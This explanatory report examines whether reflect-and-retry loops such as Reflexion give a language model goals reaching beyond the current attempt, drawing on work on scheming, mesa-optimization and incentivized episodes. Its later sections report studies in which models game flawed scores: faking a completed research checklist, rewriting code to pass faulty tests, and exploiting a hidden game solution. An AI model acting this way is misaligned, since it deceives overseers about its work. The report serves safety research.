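# Whether a reflect-and-retry loop gives the model inside it goals that reach past the current attempt

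## How a reflect-and-retry loop works

A reflect-and-retry loop can improve a language model's work without retraining it. The model tries a task, and a check determines whether it succeeded. If it failed, the model writes a short note about what went wrong, and the next attempt starts from scratch with that note in the prompt. Success rates often rise over a handful of attempts. The model's weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to a given text) stay the same across attempts, so the notes can only help as text in the prompt.

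*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) gave the loop the form that later papers copy or use as a baseline. The literature uses the same words for different things, so in this report an *attempt* means one run at a task from start to finish. Papers on reinforcement learning (training by reward) usually call this an episode. A *trial* is a series of attempts at the same task in which later attempts can read text kept from earlier ones, though *Reflexion* uses "trial" for a single attempt. The *retry loop* is the procedure around the model, mostly ordinary code, that starts an attempt, collects a score, asks for a note, stores the note and starts the next attempt.

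Fixing a draft partway through a run is part of the same attempt. Moghe and Chin (2026) make the same distinction in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*. They contrast their puzzle-solving system, which feeds failed checks back to the model within a single run, with Reflexion, which carries lessons from one run to the next.

### Reflexion step by step

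The design has three roles. Language models fill two of them, and either a language model or an ordinary program can fill the third, which is scoring.

1. The *actor* carries out the attempt. It reads the task and any stored notes, then alternates between short written thoughts and actions, such as opening a drawer in a simulated room, and reads the environment's reply after each action.
2. The evaluator scores the attempt. For question answering, Shinn and colleagues checked for an exact match with the reference answer. For household tasks they used either a language model's verdict or a crude rule: stop and reflect if the same action has brought the same reply for more than three cycles, or if the attempt has run past 30 actions. For programming, the model wrote its own tests, six at most, and ran its code against them.
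3. The *reflection writer* reads the transcript, the score and the notes so far, and writes a few sentences on which step went wrong and what to do instead. The score is often just pass or fail, so nearly everything specific in the note comes from the model's own reading of the transcript.
4. The loop adds the note to memory. Memory has a cap, usually between one and three notes, and older notes drop out as new ones arrive. The cap was there because models in 2023 could read only a limited length of text at once.
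5. The environment resets and the actor starts over with the notes in view. This goes on until the evaluator passes an attempt or the loop hits its limit on retries.

The actor and the reflection writer are roles, and very often the same model weights fill both under different prompts. The reflection step can be short. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) includes a Reflexion baseline in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes the reflections. It is prompted to write at most five sentences "that the agent will read before its next attempt on the SAME task", without restating the goal. The code then pastes the reflection into the actor's standing instructions under its own heading. If the reflection writer returns nothing, the second attempt runs without notes.

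### One task, three attempts

In an invented example, a model must use a text interface to an office calendar to book a room for eight people on Thursday at two o'clock and send the team a confirmation. A script checks the result and returns only "pass" or "fail". Memory can hold three notes and starts empty.

In the first attempt the actor sees the task and nothing else. It searches for rooms that are free on Thursday at two, books the first on the list, which is called Birch, and sends the confirmation to the three colleagues whose addresses are on screen. The script returns "fail". The reflection writer reads the transcript, in which the booking page gave Birch's capacity as six, and writes:

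> I booked Birch because it was first on the list, but it seats six and the meeting has eight people. In the next attempt I will check the number of seats before I book.

The calendar resets, so the Birch booking is gone. The second attempt begins with the task and this note. The actor opens one room page after another until it reaches Cedar, which seats ten, and books it. It again sends the confirmation to the same three colleagues and finishes. The script returns "fail" a second time, and a second note goes into memory:

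> Cedar seats ten and is free on Thursday at two, so the room was right. But I wrote to three people and the team has eight. In the next attempt I will book Cedar, then find the team's mailing list and send the confirmation there.

The third attempt begins with the task and both notes. The actor books Cedar straight away, looks up the mailing list and sends the confirmation. The script returns "pass" and the loop stops.

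The actor in the third attempt has no memory of Birch beyond the sentence it has just read. If a person had typed the same two notes into the prompt, the third attempt would have had the same chance of success. If memory had held only one note, the third attempt would have started without the first one. That would have done no harm here, because the second note names Cedar. If the second note had mentioned only the mailing list, the actor could easily have booked Birch again.

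Real notes are messier. In one of the household tasks that Shinn and colleagues print, the actor has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picks up the mug from a desk that also has the lamp on it, goes to another desk, tries to switch on a lamp that is not there, and fails. According to the note, the mistake was looking for the mug before the lamp. The note also records where the lamp was and adds, "In the next trial, I will go to desk 1". In the second attempt the actor goes to desk 1, still picks up the mug first, switches on the lamp and succeeds. The note helped because it recorded the lamp's location, and its diagnosis was irrelevant.

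### The policy as weights plus memory

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* maps what an agent observes to the probability of each action it could take. The usual way to change a policy is to change the model's weights. Shinn and colleagues count the memory as part of the policy too, so storing a note changes the policy even though the weights don't change. They liken the note to a gradient, the signal that sets the direction of each change in weight training.

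Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, write the same idea as a formula. The policy in attempt *n* is

$$\pi^{(n)}(\cdot) = \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid H^{(n)})$$

where θ stands for the weights and H⁽ⁿ⁾ for the text kept from earlier attempts. From one attempt to the next, H changes and θ does not. In the room-booking example H is empty at first, then holds one note, then two, and these are three different policies from one model.

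One can say that the policy improved or that the same model got a better prompt, and no observation would distinguish the two descriptions. But the choice affects what people mean when they say "the agent" learned from its mistakes. Under the definition that Shinn and colleagues use, what learned is the combination of the model and a text file.

### What the notes add

The method became well known for its 2023 results, which are now dated. On AlfWorld, a set of 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation, the loop solved 130 within 12 attempts, and Shinn and colleagues reported a gain of 22 percentage points over their baselines. On HotPotQA, which asks questions that take several Wikipedia articles to answer, the gain was 20 points. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, the loop reached 91%, compared with 80% for GPT-4 answering once.

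The loop did not work everywhere. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, the score fell from 80.1% to 77.1% because the evaluator was unreliable. Code that passed the tests the model had written for itself was still wrong 16% of the time, against about 1% on HumanEval. On WebShop, a simulated online store, Shinn and colleagues stopped the runs after four attempts showed no improvement. Written reflection seems to need a decent score to work from. On 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust, the model alone solved 60%. It still solved 60% with tests but no reflection, 52% with reflection but no tests, and 68% with both.

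Some of the improvement in any such loop comes from trying again, since a model that samples its output will do something different the second time. Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured how much in *VRL-Bench* by comparing Reflexion with retries that carried no notes, starting both from the same first attempt. They gave three recent small models up to six attempts at each task in WebShop and in MiniWoB, a collection of small web-page chores. Reflexion did better in four of the six combinations of model and environment and worse in two. With GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop, the notes raised success from 39% to 55%, while with GLM-4.7-FlashX they lowered it from 50% to 46%. Bai and colleagues think that a note can keep the actor working from a wrong explanation of the failure, when a fresh try would have found another route by chance.

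They also reran HotPotQA with GPT-4o-mini. Over five attempts, accuracy rose from 36% to 50% without notes and ended at 49% with them. Shinn and colleagues had reported that retrying without notes never corrected a failed answer on HotPotQA, so that part of the original case did not replicate, at least with this model.

Notes help most when the feedback identifies the defect. In *DecompGym* (2026), a benchmark on which models design algorithms for optimization problems, 119 first attempts failed. One retry with reflection succeeded in 94 of these cases, and one plain retry succeeded in 67. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the notes, because the model also saw its earlier program when it retried with reflection. Small models may gain nothing. Jiang and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights, solved 12.1% of its Sokoban puzzles within three attempts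 with Reflexion and 12.5% without it.

Notes kept after their task ends can also hurt an agent's performance on other tasks. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) compared an agent with and without a lesson from a finished episode in its memory. Many lessons helped on similar tasks but hurt performance on different ones, and broad, vague lessons did the most harm.

### How people build the loop now

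Newer systems keep the structure but use a more elaborate memory. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the handful of notes with a growing playbook of short items, each with a counter for how often it helped or misled. One prompt makes the model carry out tasks, a second makes it extract lessons from the transcripts, and a third makes it turn those lessons into new items, which ordinary code merges into the playbook. In the main experiments, the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, does all three jobs. The playbook carries over from task to task. The paper reports an average gain of 10.6% on agent tasks over strong baselines.

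Some loops add items to memory one by one because a model that rewrites the whole memory can lose most of it. In one run of an earlier method, a single rewrite shrank the memory from 18,282 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 122. Accuracy dropped from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model scored with no memory.

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a commercial version of the loop. The customer writes a rubric for good work, a separate grader checks the agent's output against it, and the agent tries again if the grader finds problems. The grader runs in its own context, so it has no access to the agent's reasoning. Between sessions, a scheduled process called "dreaming" searches past sessions for recurring mistakes and reorganizes the stored memories. The developer can review those edits before they take effect or have them applied automatically.

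### Three nested levels

All of these systems have the same layers, and it is easiest to tell them apart by what changes in each.

| Level | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The attempt | the transcript, action by action | the stored notes and the weights |
| The retry loop | the stored notes, attempt by attempt | the weights |
| Weight training | the weights, update by update | the training procedure |

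In Reflexion, the third level is training that a company finished before anyone put the model in a loop. Jiang and colleagues instead run the retry loop during weight training, with three attempts per trial. They adjust the weights based on how the attempts go, which trains the reflections too.

Jiang and colleagues' work belongs to meta-reinforcement learning, the study of how to train a system to learn quickly on new tasks. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) calls the process that adapts to a single task the inner loop and the training across many tasks the outer loop. Jiang and colleagues follow this usage, so reflecting and retrying is their "inner" loop and weight training is the outer one. Relative to a single attempt, however, the retry loop is the outer one. Because readers could apply a claim about "the outer loop" to the wrong process,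 the terms "retry loop" and "weight training" are safer.

Where an episode ends can also depend on how we describe the problem. Beck and colleagues show that one can treat a whole trial as one long episode of a larger problem, in which the agent does not know at the start which task it faces. The runs stay the same, but what counted as the next episode is now a later part of the same one.

In the room-booking example, the third attempt went better than the first because of the two notes. Both notes explicitly mention the next attempt, whereas the actor that booked Birch had no sign in its prompt that a second attempt would follow. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes the reflection writer's difficulty, which is that to learn from experience, Claude has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. The reflection writer could be planning for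 attempts it will not itself carry out, or it could be doing what its prompt asks, one note at a time. The loop improves over attempts in either case, so the improvement doesn't show whether anything inside the loop wants later attempts to go well.

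## A loop that improves and a policy with a goal: the comparison with gradient descent

Gradient descent is the standard method of training a network's weights. It measures the error in the network's outputs, calculates which way to change each weight to reduce that error, and moves all the weights a small step that way. Over many steps this produces a much better network, yet hardly anyone thinks that an image classifier trained this way cares how its next update goes. If Shinn and colleagues are right to compare a note to a gradient, a retry loop could improve over attempts while the model inside it cares no more about the next attempt than the classifier does about its next update.

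### Matching the parts

One step of each process looks like this:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

$$H^{(n+1)} = H^{(n)} + R_\theta(\tau^{(n)}, s^{(n)}, H^{(n)})$$

As before, θ stands for the weights and H for the stored text. In the upper line, L is the loss (the measure of error), ∇L is its gradient and α is the step size. In the lower line, R is the reflection writer, which takes the transcript τ, the score s and the notes so far as inputs. The plus sign means pasting the new note below the old ones.

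| Weight training | Retry loop | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| weights | stored text | both carry what earlier steps achieved, but the actor can ignore a note |
| gradient | reflection | calculus fixes the gradient, while a model writes the reflection |
| optimizer step | adding the note | adding a note has no step size |
| loss | evaluator's score | the score is often just pass or fail, so it has no slope to follow |

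*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuller version of the comparison with gradient descent. The paper studies a process closely related to the retry loop, in which a model repeatedly rewrites one system prompt (its standing instructions) to do better on a whole set of questions. The software prompts the model to describe how its answer should change to get a better evaluation, then how the prompt should change to produce that change in the answer, and finally to rewrite the prompt. In the comparison, the model's reply about the answer corresponds to the derivative of the loss with respect to the answer. Its reply about the prompt corresponds to the chain rule, which carries that derivative back to the prompt, and the rewriting corresponds to the optimizer step.

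### Where the match fails

Melcer and colleagues then tested whether the process behaves as the comparison with gradient descent predicts, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with invented operations. Gradient descent on wrong answers teaches a network those answers, but when the researchers marked wrong answers as correct, the resulting prompts scored about as well as prompts built from the right ones. Gradient descent also overfits if it runs long enough on a small dataset, meaning the network keeps improving on those examples but stops improving on new ones. The researchers didn't see this pattern after a hundred steps on the same 30 questions. They think the model was mostly picking up general advice, such as to reason step by step or keep answers short, and rarely anything from a particular question. Results varied a lot between runs, so the tests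 could have missed modest effects.

One of their best prompts improved the score even though it contained a false claim, that the logic puzzles always have definite answers. For some characters, nobody can work out whether they are lying. The claim came from a language model acting as critic, which had wrongly marked an "unknown" as a mistake. It helped because the model solving the puzzles had been answering "unknown" far too often. The desk-lamp note in *Reflexion* also contained a wrong diagnosis and was followed by a better second attempt.

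A gradient is exact for the examples it comes from, whereas a reflection is a guess about why an attempt failed. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), reflecting raised pass rates for every model, but the same category of failure recurred in about 85% of 567 reflection attempts. It is also hard to tell how much a note changes a model's behavior. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that one line of instruction can change it a great deal, while a long addition can change almost nothing.

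A loop can also withhold a note after storing it. Bai and colleagues designed their loop to write reflections after each failure but show them to the actor only with a set probability. Showing them every time did not always give the highest success rate.

So a reflection is a much less dependable signal than a gradient. That makes the retry loop a worse optimizer, but it has little bearing on whether the model has goals. However, the model's own weights produce the update, as the small θ attached to R in the lower formula indicates. This difference from gradient descent could bear on whether the model has goals, and the strongest reply to the comparison starts from it.

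### The argument from the loop to the policy

It is tempting to reason as follows.

1. The retry loop raises success over successive attempts.
2. Whatever raises success over successive attempts optimizes for success in later attempts.
3. The policy is part of the loop.
4. So the policy optimizes for success in later attempts.

Even if the premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a part need not share the properties of the whole. For example, a heating system with a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, but the radiator in that system has no target temperature.

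Gradient descent also lowers loss over successive updates, and the network is part of that process. The same reasoning would therefore wrongly imply that every image classifier is optimizing for its own later updates.

"Optimizes for" has two meanings here as well. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) separates them. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Good results alone can't settle whether something is an optimizer, since that depends on its internal workings.

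The claim that the loop optimizes for later success is true if "optimizes for" only means "tends to bring about", but in that sense it implies nothing about goals. If the phrase means searching for ways to make later attempts succeed, a rising success rate is not enough to establish the claim.

In fact the success rate can rise when nothing changes at all. Suppose an actor with no notes has the same chance *p* of passing each time, and the loop stops at the first pass. The chance that it has passed within *n* attempts is

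$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p* = 30%, the chance of at least one success is 30% after one attempt, 51% after two and 66% after three. The policy is the same in all three attempts. *Are Retrials All You Need?* (Potamitis, 2025) found that plain retries of this kind often outperform more elaborate reasoning methods.

### A loop that stores random hints

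A loop can improve the policy without any part of the loop aiming at later attempts. Plain retrying is also a counterexample, but it might seem too easy because the policy never gets better.

The room-booking task could be run without the reflection writer. A program would instead draw a random sentence from a long list that includes "Check the number of seats", "Use short sentences" and "Begin with the last item on the page". It would put the sentence in the actor's prompt, run enough attempts to measure the success rate, and keep the sentence only if the rate beat the best so far.

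Say the actor succeeds 30% of the time without a useful hint and 80% of the time with one, and that one sentence in ten is useful. After *n* draws, the expected success rate is

$$0.3 + 0.5\,(1 - 0.9^n)$$

which is 63% after ten draws and 74% after twenty. The actor books rooms, the random number generator picks sentences, and the comparison code checks which of two numbers is larger. None of them represents a future attempt, let alone prefers that it go well.

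The loop as a whole is an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, since it searches through sentences and keeps the ones that score high. But the program around the model does the searching, so an actor whose only goal is to complete the current booking would produce the same improvement curve.

Something close to this works in practice. In *Strings from the Library of Babel*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) took prompts for sentiment and topic classification, which usually have a short cue such as "Answer:" between the text and the label, and replaced the cue with random strings of tokens. They tried up to 160 strings on 64 labeled examples and kept the best, which looked like gibberish or rows of punctuation. Across nine tasks, these strings beat the human-written cue by a relative 10% on average and came within 1% of methods that have a language model propose the wording. A random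 string had a more than 40% chance of beating the human-written cue.

Real reflections work differently from random hints. *SRPO* (2026) compared reflections written for the problem at hand with reflections borrowed from other problems in the same format. The borrowed reflections did worse, and only 8–15% of them contained information relevant to the new problem, against 78–91% of the matching ones. So the content of a reflection usually matters, and a model that understands the failure writes better reflections than random generation would produce. The random-hint loop is a counterexample to the inference that a policy has a goal because its loop improves, but it would be a poor description of Reflexion.

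### Does training on reward produce a policy that wants reward?

AI safety researchers have had a longer version of this argument about reinforcement learning. Training strengthens whatever behavior earned reward, so the policy ends up collecting a lot of reward. The researchers disagree about whether the policy then aims at reward.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that training an agent with reward doesn't generally make it a reward optimizer. Turner uses that term for an agent that, when it has to choose, reliably takes the reward and leaves the task unfinished rather than finishing the task without reward. When a robot gets reward for putting trash in a bin, training strengthens the computations that led it to do so, and these are mostly about trash. Training strengthens thoughts about reward only if the robot was already having them and acting on them.

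Turner answers the objection that training selects for agents with high reward by arguing that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that pursue it. Selecting for reward also selects for everything correlated with it. If the goal is the only red object in a training maze, an agent that seeks red things scores as well as one that seeks reward.

Hubinger and colleagues made the evolutionary point in 2019. They treat evolution as a base optimizer, the process that does the selecting, and human brains as optimizers that evolution produced and that have their own objectives. People who decide not to have children are pursuing their own objectives and doing badly by evolution's objective. The example shows that selection can produce something whose goals differ from what the selection favored. Hubinger and colleagues warn that the analogy doesn't hold up under close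 scrutiny, so it is probably best to use it only for that limited point.

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly according to the rewards it gets, without planning over a model of the environment. That leaves out systems that plan, and one reply in the forum discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* gives the Go-playing program AlphaGo as an example. Its search picks moves by their estimated chance of winning, plus a bonus for moves it has explored less. Since winning earns the reward, this search seems to optimize for reward.

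Another reply in that discussion disputes even the narrower claim. In its example, only the left of two levers gives a reward, and training teaches a simple network with no memory to pull left. If the levers are swapped after training stops, the network keeps pulling left indefinitely. A second network also receives its past rewards as input and is trained through several such swaps. When the levers are swapped again with its weights frozen, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times without reward, then switches. The training method was model-free, but it produced a policy that tracks reward and adjusts to it.

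A language model in a retry loop is much closer to the network that sees its rewards, because its weights are frozen and it can see a record of its past failures. Unlike either network, it also starts out knowing what a score is and why people want high ones, because it learned this from ordinary text. Turner writes that starting from a pretrained language model matters in ways he had not analyzed.

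The lever example is weaker evidence for cross-attempt goals than it might seem. Once the evidence favors the right lever, pulling it is the best choice for the next pull, so a network that aimed only to maximize reward on that pull would switch too. According to the same reply, a short fixed rule that switches levers after enough failures could replace the trained network. A network can therefore adjust quickly to past scores without planning, and its doing so doesn't show that it would give up reward now for the sake of later pulls.

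High scores could come from several different motives. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) describes three kinds of AI that training on reward could favor about equally. One wants reward or something close to it. Another has an unrelated long-term aim and pursues reward because that keeps it in use. The third has a mix of narrower motives that happen to produce high reward together. Similarly, scores in a retry loop could rise because the actor wants the whole trial to go well, or because it wants to do the current task and finds useful advice in its prompt.

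### Loops that exploit a flawed score

Before 2024, most evidence of systems exploiting a score came from training that changed their weights. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) showed that a feedback loop can lead a model to do this even when its weights are fixed. Reward hacking is the usual term for getting a better score without doing the job better.

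Pan and colleagues had one model play both author and judge. The judge scored a college application essay and gave feedback, and the author revised it, for five rounds that together count as one attempt. Human graders scored the essays by the same rubric without seeing the exchange. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose well above the human ones and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. A second copy of the judge, which saw each essay on its own, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap was clear when author and judge saw the same amount of earlier discussion and statistically insignificant when they didn't. The researchers suspect that a model in both roles misreads the rubric the same way in each.

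None of this requires an author that looks ahead. In every round the author gets a prompt to improve the essay in light of the feedback, and an author that tried only to please the judge in that round would drift the same way.

GPT-4 showed a smaller gap than GPT-3.5, which suggested that stronger models might be less prone to the problem. The later *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) used a proper retry loop and found the opposite trend. A model could pass its tasks only by cheating. In one, the model had to edit a checklist to make it look as if it had done research that it hadn't. GPT-4o-mini never did this in 10,000 single attempts, but it did so in 2% of trials when it could see its reward, reflect and try again. The rate was higher for more capable models and reached 97%. No model edited its own reward function unless the researchers had also fine-tuned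 it. Because honest work could not earn a high reward in these tasks, the figures are a poor guide to how often models would cheat when honest work could succeed.

Newer models still do this. *COBALT* (2026) gave models faulty test results for their code, and even the latest models often rewrote the code to suit the faulty tests. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory kept between games and the solution hidden somewhere they could find it. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often needed several games to discover the cheat, but after using it once they almost always used it again. Two other models never cheated. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), agents given memories of past cases started gaming their feedback, and none of the models behaved unsafely without those memories.

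Wahi describes a deployed system where a prompt change raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had the model use vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but the model got no better at its job of identifying defects. Wahi points out that an optimizer can exploit an evaluator's weakness without representing it, because it only has to keep whatever scores well. Selection by score doesn't always increase this kind of exploitation. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports that reward hacking fell from 55% to 32% along a line of agents chosen by score.

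A reflect-and-retry loop can strongly optimize a score, good or bad, even when the model's weights are fixed. But in all of these experiments the cheating raised the score within the same attempt, so it is not evidence that the model had a goal reaching past that attempt.

### When the model computes its own update

The strongest reply to the gradient comparison is that in a retry loop, the optimizing happens inside the model. In weight training, a fixed formula updates the network from outside. The network affects the result, since the gradient depends on its weights and outputs, but it doesn't affect how the formula turns errors into changes. In a retry loop, the model itself compares possible fixes and writes down the one it expects to work, in words it will understand when it reads them back. The same weights often then carry out the plan.

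Writing a reflection looks a lot like optimization in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because the reflection writer searches through possible plans for one that would succeed in the next attempt. Gradient descent has no corresponding step inside the network.

McKee-Reid and colleagues print a transcript that shows part of the search. A version of GPT-4o-mini that they had fine-tuned on two easier tasks first reported honestly that a checklist was incomplete. Told that its reward was low and asked to reflect, it wrote a plan to mark the list as complete, and it did so in the second attempt. The model got from a low score to a dishonest plan in its own writing, whereas in the random-hint loop the code around the model would have had to produce that plan by chance.

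A model may do some optimizing even without written reflection. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) proposed that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, learn to run a small optimization process of their own as they read a text. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) reported that controlled experiments had shown this for simple learning tasks, but that it was unknown which other objectives transformers could pursue this way. The objective in those experiments was to predict well from the text so far, so they provide little evidence about whether a model would care about a later attempt.

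The retry loop also brings learning and acting back together. As *Two notions of a goal: target states vs success metrics* observes, an agent whose training has ended only acts, while one that keeps learning does both at once. An ordinary deployed classifier has no next update to influence, but an actor in a retry loop has something like one, because the reflection writer will read its transcript. If the actor cared about later attempts, it could act now in ways that produce more useful notes.

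The reply shows that the model can do a real share of the loop's optimizing. But the reflection writer may plan for the next attempt simply because its prompt asks for a plan, without having that attempt's success as a goal. The planning also belongs to the reflection writer's role. When the same model acts under a different prompt, it treats "check the number of seats" as advice about the task at hand, and following that advice serves the current attempt.

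As the comparison with gradient descent suggests, a process can steadily improve a policy without the policy aiming at the improvement, whether the process updates notes or weights. A rising success rate therefore doesn't establish that the actor or the reflection writer has a goal that reaches past the current attempt. But the comparison fails as reassurance that the model can't have such a goal because all the optimizing happens outside it. To find out whether it has one, we would need a case where doing well now conflicts with doing well later.

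## What counts as a goal that reaches past the current attempt

Suppose the actor in the room-booking task can open only eight pages before the calendar resets. It could book a room that looks large enough and send the confirmation, or it could spend all eight pages looking up how many seats each room has, so that the next attempt starts with a full list. The second option guarantees failure now but makes success later much more likely. An actor that chooses it for the sake of the next attempt has a *cross-attempt goal*, meaning a goal for which it would accept a worse result now to get better results in later attempts.

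The actor's concern for later attempts can be written as a number. The actor behaves as if it were maximizing

$$r_n + g\,r_{n+1} + g^2\,r_{n+2} + \dots$$

where r is the result of each attempt, starting with the current one, and *g* is the weight the actor gives each attempt relative to the one before. A *myopic* actor has *g* = 0. If *g* is 1, the actor cares as much about the last attempt as about this one. The formula describes a pattern of choices, and an actor could fit it without calculating anything.

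Planning within the current attempt doesn't count, because a myopic actor would do it too. For example, a model may write "an" because its next word will be "orangutan", and an agent may check the number of seats before it books.

### Two meanings of "episode"

The stretch of time that matters in training can be longer or shorter than what designers call an attempt. Carlsmith (2023), in *Two concepts of an "episode" (Section 2.2.1 of "Scheming AIs")*, separates two meanings of "episode". The *intuitive episode* is a natural-seeming unit that ends with a reward, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The *incentivized episode* is the stretch of time that training directly pressures the model to care about, and its length depends on which outcomes the weight updates respond to. If training ran from January 1 to July 1, the incentivized episode could be much shorter than six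 months but no longer, because no update could respond to anything that happened after training ended.

Carlsmith's example is an agent that chooses once a day between taking 1 point of reward for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. The designers call each day an episode, but that doesn't settle whether training will teach the agent to give. Carlsmith tentatively thinks that simple policy gradient methods teach it to take. Each update reinforces the action that earns more that day and gives no credit to the previous day's choice to give. Some other algorithms, and selection among whole training runs, can teach it to give.

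In a Reflexion loop, each attempt is an intuitive episode. The weights don't change, so the loop can't lengthen the incentivized episode. If the model cares about later attempts, that concern comes from its earlier training or from the text it reads. Jiang and colleagues train on three attempts together, so the update for the first attempt depends partly on how the later ones went. The incentivized episode therefore covers all three attempts, even if the designers call each one an episode.

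A model's goals can reach further than the incentivized episode. Suppose training rewards a model for the gold coins it collects in a ten-minute episode. A model that wants as many coins as possible over all time could earn the same reward as one that cares only about the episode, provided it never gives up coins during the episode to get more later. Carlsmith points out that goals don't come with time limits by default. A model that learns to "solve the math problem I've been given" in five-minute episodes might still care about the solution after the five minutes are up.

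An actor in a retry loop could likewise want the room booked and not mind which attempt it happens in. That is already a goal that reaches past the current attempt, and a fairly ordinary one. But a goal can also stay within the attempt without mentioning attempts. In Carlsmith's example, a model cares about whether its reply is honest, but not about what the reply leads to.

### The objection that the concept is confused

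A commenter on Carlsmith's post argues that the incentivized episode is a confused concept. Carlsmith defines it as a span beyond which training doesn't directly pressure the model to care what happens. The commenter replies that no definition can guarantee this, because we can know which outcomes produce the updates but can't infer from that which goals the updates encourage. The commenter therefore proposes the name "incentivizing episode" instead.

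In the commenter's example, trainers reward behavior that indicates concern for the distant future, or use interpretability tools to find and reward the internal patterns that constitute that concern. Every update would respond to something happening now, so the incentivized episode would be short. Yet the trainers would have built the process to produce long-term goals, so it would be odd to deny that it directly pressures the model to have them. The commenter thinks that "directness" mostly reflects which effects are obvious to us, and that what matters is how reliably goals beyond the episode go together with good performance within it.

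The comment is the only one on the post and has no reply there, but Carlsmith had already conceded part of the point in the text. Carlsmith allows that designers might use short-term rewards so skillfully that a model earns the most reward by pursuing long-term profit, and accepts that training then "directly pressures" the model toward the longer goal. Carlsmith would still call that goal "beyond-episode", because the distant profits never influenced an update, but admits that a precise definition is difficult.

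The objection is right that a short episode does not imply short-term goals. The episode is still a meaningful span, because which outcomes the updates depended on is a fact about how training ran. In a retry loop, the length of the episode and the reach of the model's goals can differ. If a judge rewards a reflection as soon as the model has written it, because the judge expects it to help, the update depends on nothing that happens in the next attempt. Carlsmith explicitly excludes such forecasts from the definition, so the incentivized episode ends with the reflection. But the training still favors reflections that help the next attempt.

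### Incentives that are present, revealed and pursued

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, offer terms that avoid some of this trouble. An incentive for a behavior is *present* to the extent that the behavior would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to show the behavior more often than chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

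Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends news articles and earns a score for predicting which ones people will click. Some people are easier to predict than others, so the system would score better if the unpredictable ones left. That incentive is present from the start, but it may stay hidden if the system learns only from the immediate result of each recommendation. Their experiments showed that a change in the training method can reveal this kind of incentive without any change to the scoring. Even then, the system may not act on it, perhaps because it can't work out which articles drive which people away.

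Whether a retry loop contains an incentive depends on which score the loop counts. Surveying all the rooms lowers the score of the first attempt but may raise the total for the trial. The term "revealed" is harder to apply when the weights are frozen, because it is defined by what a learner would come to do with more training. The most natural choice of learner in that case is the model together with its notes.

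Including later results in the training objective doesn't guarantee that the policy will act to improve them. *First-Explore, then Exploit*, a 2023 paper on agents trained for their total reward over a series of episodes, identifies tasks where the leading methods score badly however long they train. In these tasks, the best policy gives up reward early to learn something, which raises the total only if the agent then reliably uses what it learned. An agent that doesn't yet do so gets a lower total when it explores, so training can discourage exploration before the agent learns to benefit from it.

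### Four claims about a model that "aims at later attempts"

Someone who says that a model aims at later attempts could mean any of four things:

- its results improve over attempts;
- its training depended on later results;
- it behaves as if later results mattered;
- it represents later results as something to bring about.

The random-hint loop improved its results even though its actor could have been entirely myopic. The agents in *First-Explore* were trained on later results but didn't act to improve them. The coin collector could act to improve later results that its training never depended on, if someone offered it the trade after training had ended.

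Representing a later result is also different from acting to bring it about. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) had models buy produce for a simulated wholesaler for 90 days. The model started each morning in a fresh conversation, with a notebook it had kept on earlier days. In some versions, customers who received short deliveries ordered less in the following weeks, and the model could prevent this by paying extra for emergency supplies.

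Nine models played 323 of these 90-day quarters. In 69 quarters, the model wrote that orders were falling because of its own earlier shortfalls, but it also protected all six customers within three mornings of writing that in only 12. GPT-6 Astra raised its orders in only 3 of 26 cases where it had advised more stock in its notes. The advice was good, since profit rose when the researchers replayed such cases with the extra orders placed. These models represented the delayed effect well enough to describe it, but that representation had little influence on what they bought.

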